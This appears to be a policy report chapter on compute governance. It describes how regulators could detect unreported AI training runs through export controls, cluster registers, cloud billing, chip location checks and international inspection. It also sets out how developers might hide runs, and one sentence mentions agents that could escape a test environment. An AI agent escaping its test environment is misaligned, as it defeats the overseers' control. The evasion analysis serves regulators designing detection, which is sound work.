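Requiring a licence to train a model achieves little if developers can train one without applying and go undetected. Reporting duties have the same weakness, because the regulator learns only what developers send. To detect unreported work, the regulator needs another source of evidence, and most proposals rely on the hardware for it.

### Why chips are easier to follow than code

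AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and civil liberties limit how closely a government can watch engineers. Computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, install and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for using chips to govern AI.

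A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and the electricity and cooling they need make the building hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run. Few firms can make these chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML produced.

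Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, expected any regime to include rules on deployment. But they thought such rules inadequate for the worst risks, partly because a regulator cannot find every copy of a finished model. Training is easier to detect because it needs so many chips at once.

Hardware checks can reveal only some of what a regulator needs to know. In May 2026, they might have shown that OpenAI had enough chips to train its research models, but not that agents could escape the test environment.

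### Working out what a cluster could train

A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task. The hardware method of estimating training compute also gives the most compute a cluster could use for training in a given time: number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieve) × seconds.

Take Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Could it pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months? The calculation needs four assumptions:

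1. Every chip works on the same training run.
2. The developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and runs at about half the speed, or 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
3. Utilisation is 40 per cent, because chips often wait for data or for one another.
4. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, without a long interruption.

The total is 8 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the cluster would cross the threshold after about 36 days. But the number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

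| Case | Total after 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 36 |
| Central estimate, half the chips on other work | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 72 |
| Highest chip estimate | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 21 |
| Lowest chip estimate | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 81 |
| Lowest chip estimate, 30 per cent utilisation | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 109 |

On the same assumptions, a cluster would need about 33,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. This is only a measure of capacity, so a regulator would need other evidence to know what a cluster had been used for.

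### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Who abroad is buying advanced chips | What the buyer trains; anything about chips sold at home | In force in the United States, and extended in November |
| Register of large clusters | Who could carry out a large run | Whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or idle | The American reporting duty ended in January 2025 |
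| Reports from cloud providers | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Runs on a developer's own chips; what the model can do | No general American duty, but some customer checks under export rules |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is where the buyer said it would be | Who is using it, and for what | Proposed in Congress |
| International inspection | Whether declared sites match their declarations | Sites that nobody has declared or found | No agreement in force |

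### Export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries, so in November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

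"Significant" means roughly the combined computing power of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions above, 750 H100s would need almost 11 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model, though it exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

A safety law could borrow several provisions from the US export rule for advanced AI chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, and it still applies if a data centre later changes how it uses its chips. Exporters are expected to keep records of foreign data centres' checks on who owns their customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited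 use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If each matched an H100, they would be enough for four clusters of the minimum size. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

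Export controls can slow foreign developers, but they are not a check on domestic developers, because an American company does not need an export licence to buy chips from Nvidia and install them in Texas.

### Registers of large clusters

For a little over a year, the United States had the beginnings of a register of large computing clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its location and total computing power. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models also had to report their current and planned training, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests.

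The US Department of Commerce sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed regular reporting that September. The proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and clusters with very fast connections that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to confirm in seven more quarterly reports that nothing had changed (Federal Register, 2024).

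The training threshold and the cluster threshold did not fit together well. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 51,000 H100s at 8-bit speed, but 33,000 are enough to train a model above the training threshold in 90 days. A developer that hid its training run could therefore have stayed off the cluster register too. A legislature can avoid this by calculating the cluster threshold from the training threshold and the longest run it wants to detect. Detecting a six-month run would require registering clusters of about 16,000 H100s.

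President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal had not yet become a final rule. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

Outsiders can work out some of the information that a missing register would have held. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe how Epoch AI made its estimate from satellite images. The researchers identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales at the time to judge which chips were inside. Coloured blurs in the images suggested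 that the fans were turning, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower.

The images also show that the northern part of the site has buildings almost identical to the others but far fewer cooling towers, so it probably doesn't contain powerful AI chips. Even with the images, the highest estimate for the site is nearly four times the lowest. A register backed by inspection would be much more precise.

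### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from a cloud company, which has to record how much they use to bill them. A 90-day run on 33,000 chips comes to about 71 million chip-hours, and any provider would notice such a customer. The billing records also give an upper limit on the customer's training compute.

The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set a better test, the order presumed that a model could do this if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have had to verify each customer's identity and keep records of payments and internet addresses, according to the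 Federal Register (2023). This part was revoked with the rest of the order. The nearest American equivalent is now the customer checks in November's export rule, which are meant to find Chinese ownership rather than unsafe training.

Reports from cloud providers don't cover developers that own their data centres. Some companies are both developer and cloud provider, so they would be reporting on themselves. A customer could also rent smaller amounts from several providers, each of which would see nothing unusual, although dividing one training run among unconnected clusters would slow it down. A law can make split rentals easier to detect by requiring providers to send their reports to one agency, which adds them up by customer and parent company.

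Billing records do not show whether the chips were used to train a model or run one. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring workloads so that a regulator could learn what type of work a cluster was doing without seeing its content. They present this as an idea to explore, and a statute should not yet depend on it.

### Finding out where a chip is

A register goes out of date when someone moves the chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips and make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but it does not appear to have become law.

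One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could reroute location-check messages through other networks or disable them. Rerouting is less of a problem for this method than he suggests, because a detour adds time and makes the chip seem further away. The method would fail if someone copied the secret key that identifies the chip and answered from a computer in Singapore. If smugglers disabled the messages, the lack of an answer would at least be a reason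 to send an inspector.

His better objection is that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in a Singapore data centre might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. Location checks help enforce export controls and keep a register accurate, but they do not identify a training run.

### Inspection under an international agreement

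Countries that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that the others were complying. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips. They point to the treaty on chemical weapons, which already controls some of the ingredients as well as the finished weapons. Satellite images could also help to check large data centres.

Each country might first declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would count the chips, compare the totals with manufacturers' sales and investigate any missing chips. To check a particular training run, they could ask the developer to save copies of the model at intervals and then repeat a short stretch of the training in front of them. If the result matched the next saved copy, the developer's records for that stretch would be credible.

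Checking compliance through chips would be harder than nuclear inspection in one respect. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of what it calculated last month. Inspectors would have to rely on logs made during the run, so the agreement would need to be in place before it started.

No such agreement is in force. Early in 2026 the Trump administration considered more limited access. A draft export rule would have required foreign buyers of 200,000 or more chips to let American export officers visit the sites, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. The administration withdrew the draft in March, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. The visits would have been a condition of sale, so only countries that needed American chips would have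 had a reason to accept them.

### Hiding a run

Developers could avoid attention by spreading a training run over many sites. At Horinger's rate of power use, 33,000 H100-equivalents need about 70 megawatts, or 7 megawatts at each of ten sites. A site that size would not stand out in a satellite image. The 2023 order's interim definition covered only machines in a single data centre, so it would not have covered this arrangement. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that a Chinese network connecting 40 cities achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence about frontier training, because the claim comes from the network's operators and covers AI work in general.

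Spreading chips across several data centres does not reduce the number a developer has to buy, so sales records would still show them. The largest developers also keep building bigger sites. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that large single sites make it easier to train more capable models.

More efficient training methods are harder to counter. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a training run that takes 33,000 H100s today will take about 3,600 in two years. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that some specialised models may be dangerous even at a small scale. Like compute thresholds, hardware checks are therefore less effective against developers who reproduce an ability later.

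The largest companies can hide a training run most easily, because they use the same kinds of chips for customers and for research. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A 90-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP would use 2 per cent of them. Nobody could detect the run by looking at the buildings, and the company's total electricity bill would hardly change.

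Automated AI research is even harder to detect. A research agent and a customer's chatbot both run a finished model, so a monitor that could tell training from running a model still could not tell them apart. The regulator would need the company's own records of how it divides its computing power. It could check these to some extent, since a company that attributes 60 per cent of its chips to customers should have customer traffic and invoices to match. Falsifying the records would be harder, though still possible, because they would have to agree with figures in several other places.

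### Privacy and power over computing

A register raises the same concerns about trade secrets as other disclosures, and a list of data centres with their security measures would also help spies and saboteurs. The 2024 proposal would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential. That reduces the commercial risk, but an agency holding all this information would be a target for attack, so a law should require only totals where those are enough.

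Personal privacy is easier to protect. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing. A register that started at several thousand data-centre chips would leave out games consoles and most university laboratories. Cloud reports need more care, because a provider that inspected its customers' work would see medical records and private messages as well as training runs. Providers can, however, count chip-hours without inspecting that work.

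The more serious worry is how much power chip controls could give whoever operates them. Sastry and colleagues also discuss hardware that regulators could restrict remotely, limits on how many chips can connect to one another, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky run. Kellerman asks whether other countries could accept the United States being able to track every AI chip and shut it down remotely. A government with that power could threaten a foreign hospital system or a domestic critic, and so could a hacker who obtained the keys. The concern is realistic, since in June the American government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models at short notice.

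A law can require chips to be counted without requiring a way to switch them off remotely. A register and an inspector's right of entry are enough to discover most large unreported training runs, and a court can then order the company to stop. Remote switches would act faster, but the extra speed is rarely worth the risk when the company and its location are known. The argument for them is stronger in countries where a court order would not be obeyed, but those countries are also the least likely to buy chips that can be switched off from abroad.

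### Development moving abroad

A strict law might persuade developers to train elsewhere. The law can still apply to companies that keep their headquarters or sell their models in the regulating country, wherever they train. Under a US law of this kind, an American developer that rented chips in Malaysia would have to report the training run just as if it had taken place in Texas. This does not work for a foreign developer that needs nothing from the regulating country. The most important such developers are in China.

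China's main handicap is a shortage of chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the earlier assumptions, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but to remain far behind. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps AI chips supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

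Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. For now, a developer that left the United States would have trouble replacing the chips it gave up with Chinese ones.

Even with 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity, a training run at Horinger could pass California's threshold in a little over a month, by the calculation above. A country far behind the frontier can therefore still train models that an American law would regulate.

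Chinese developers are also learning to use Chinese chips. In December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said the chips already handled substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that, by DeepSeek's own figures, each Huawei chip earns only about 37 per cent as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's.

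All this concerns running a finished model, but training one is more demanding. A congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop an earlier model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

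The size of the gap depends partly on American policy. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government that wanted strict rules at home would weaken its own position by allowing those chips to be exported freely. But withholding them gives China more reason to build an independent supply chain, and chips that no American company has designed or sold will not appear in an American register. Finding those chips would take satellite images, intelligence or China's consent to inspection.
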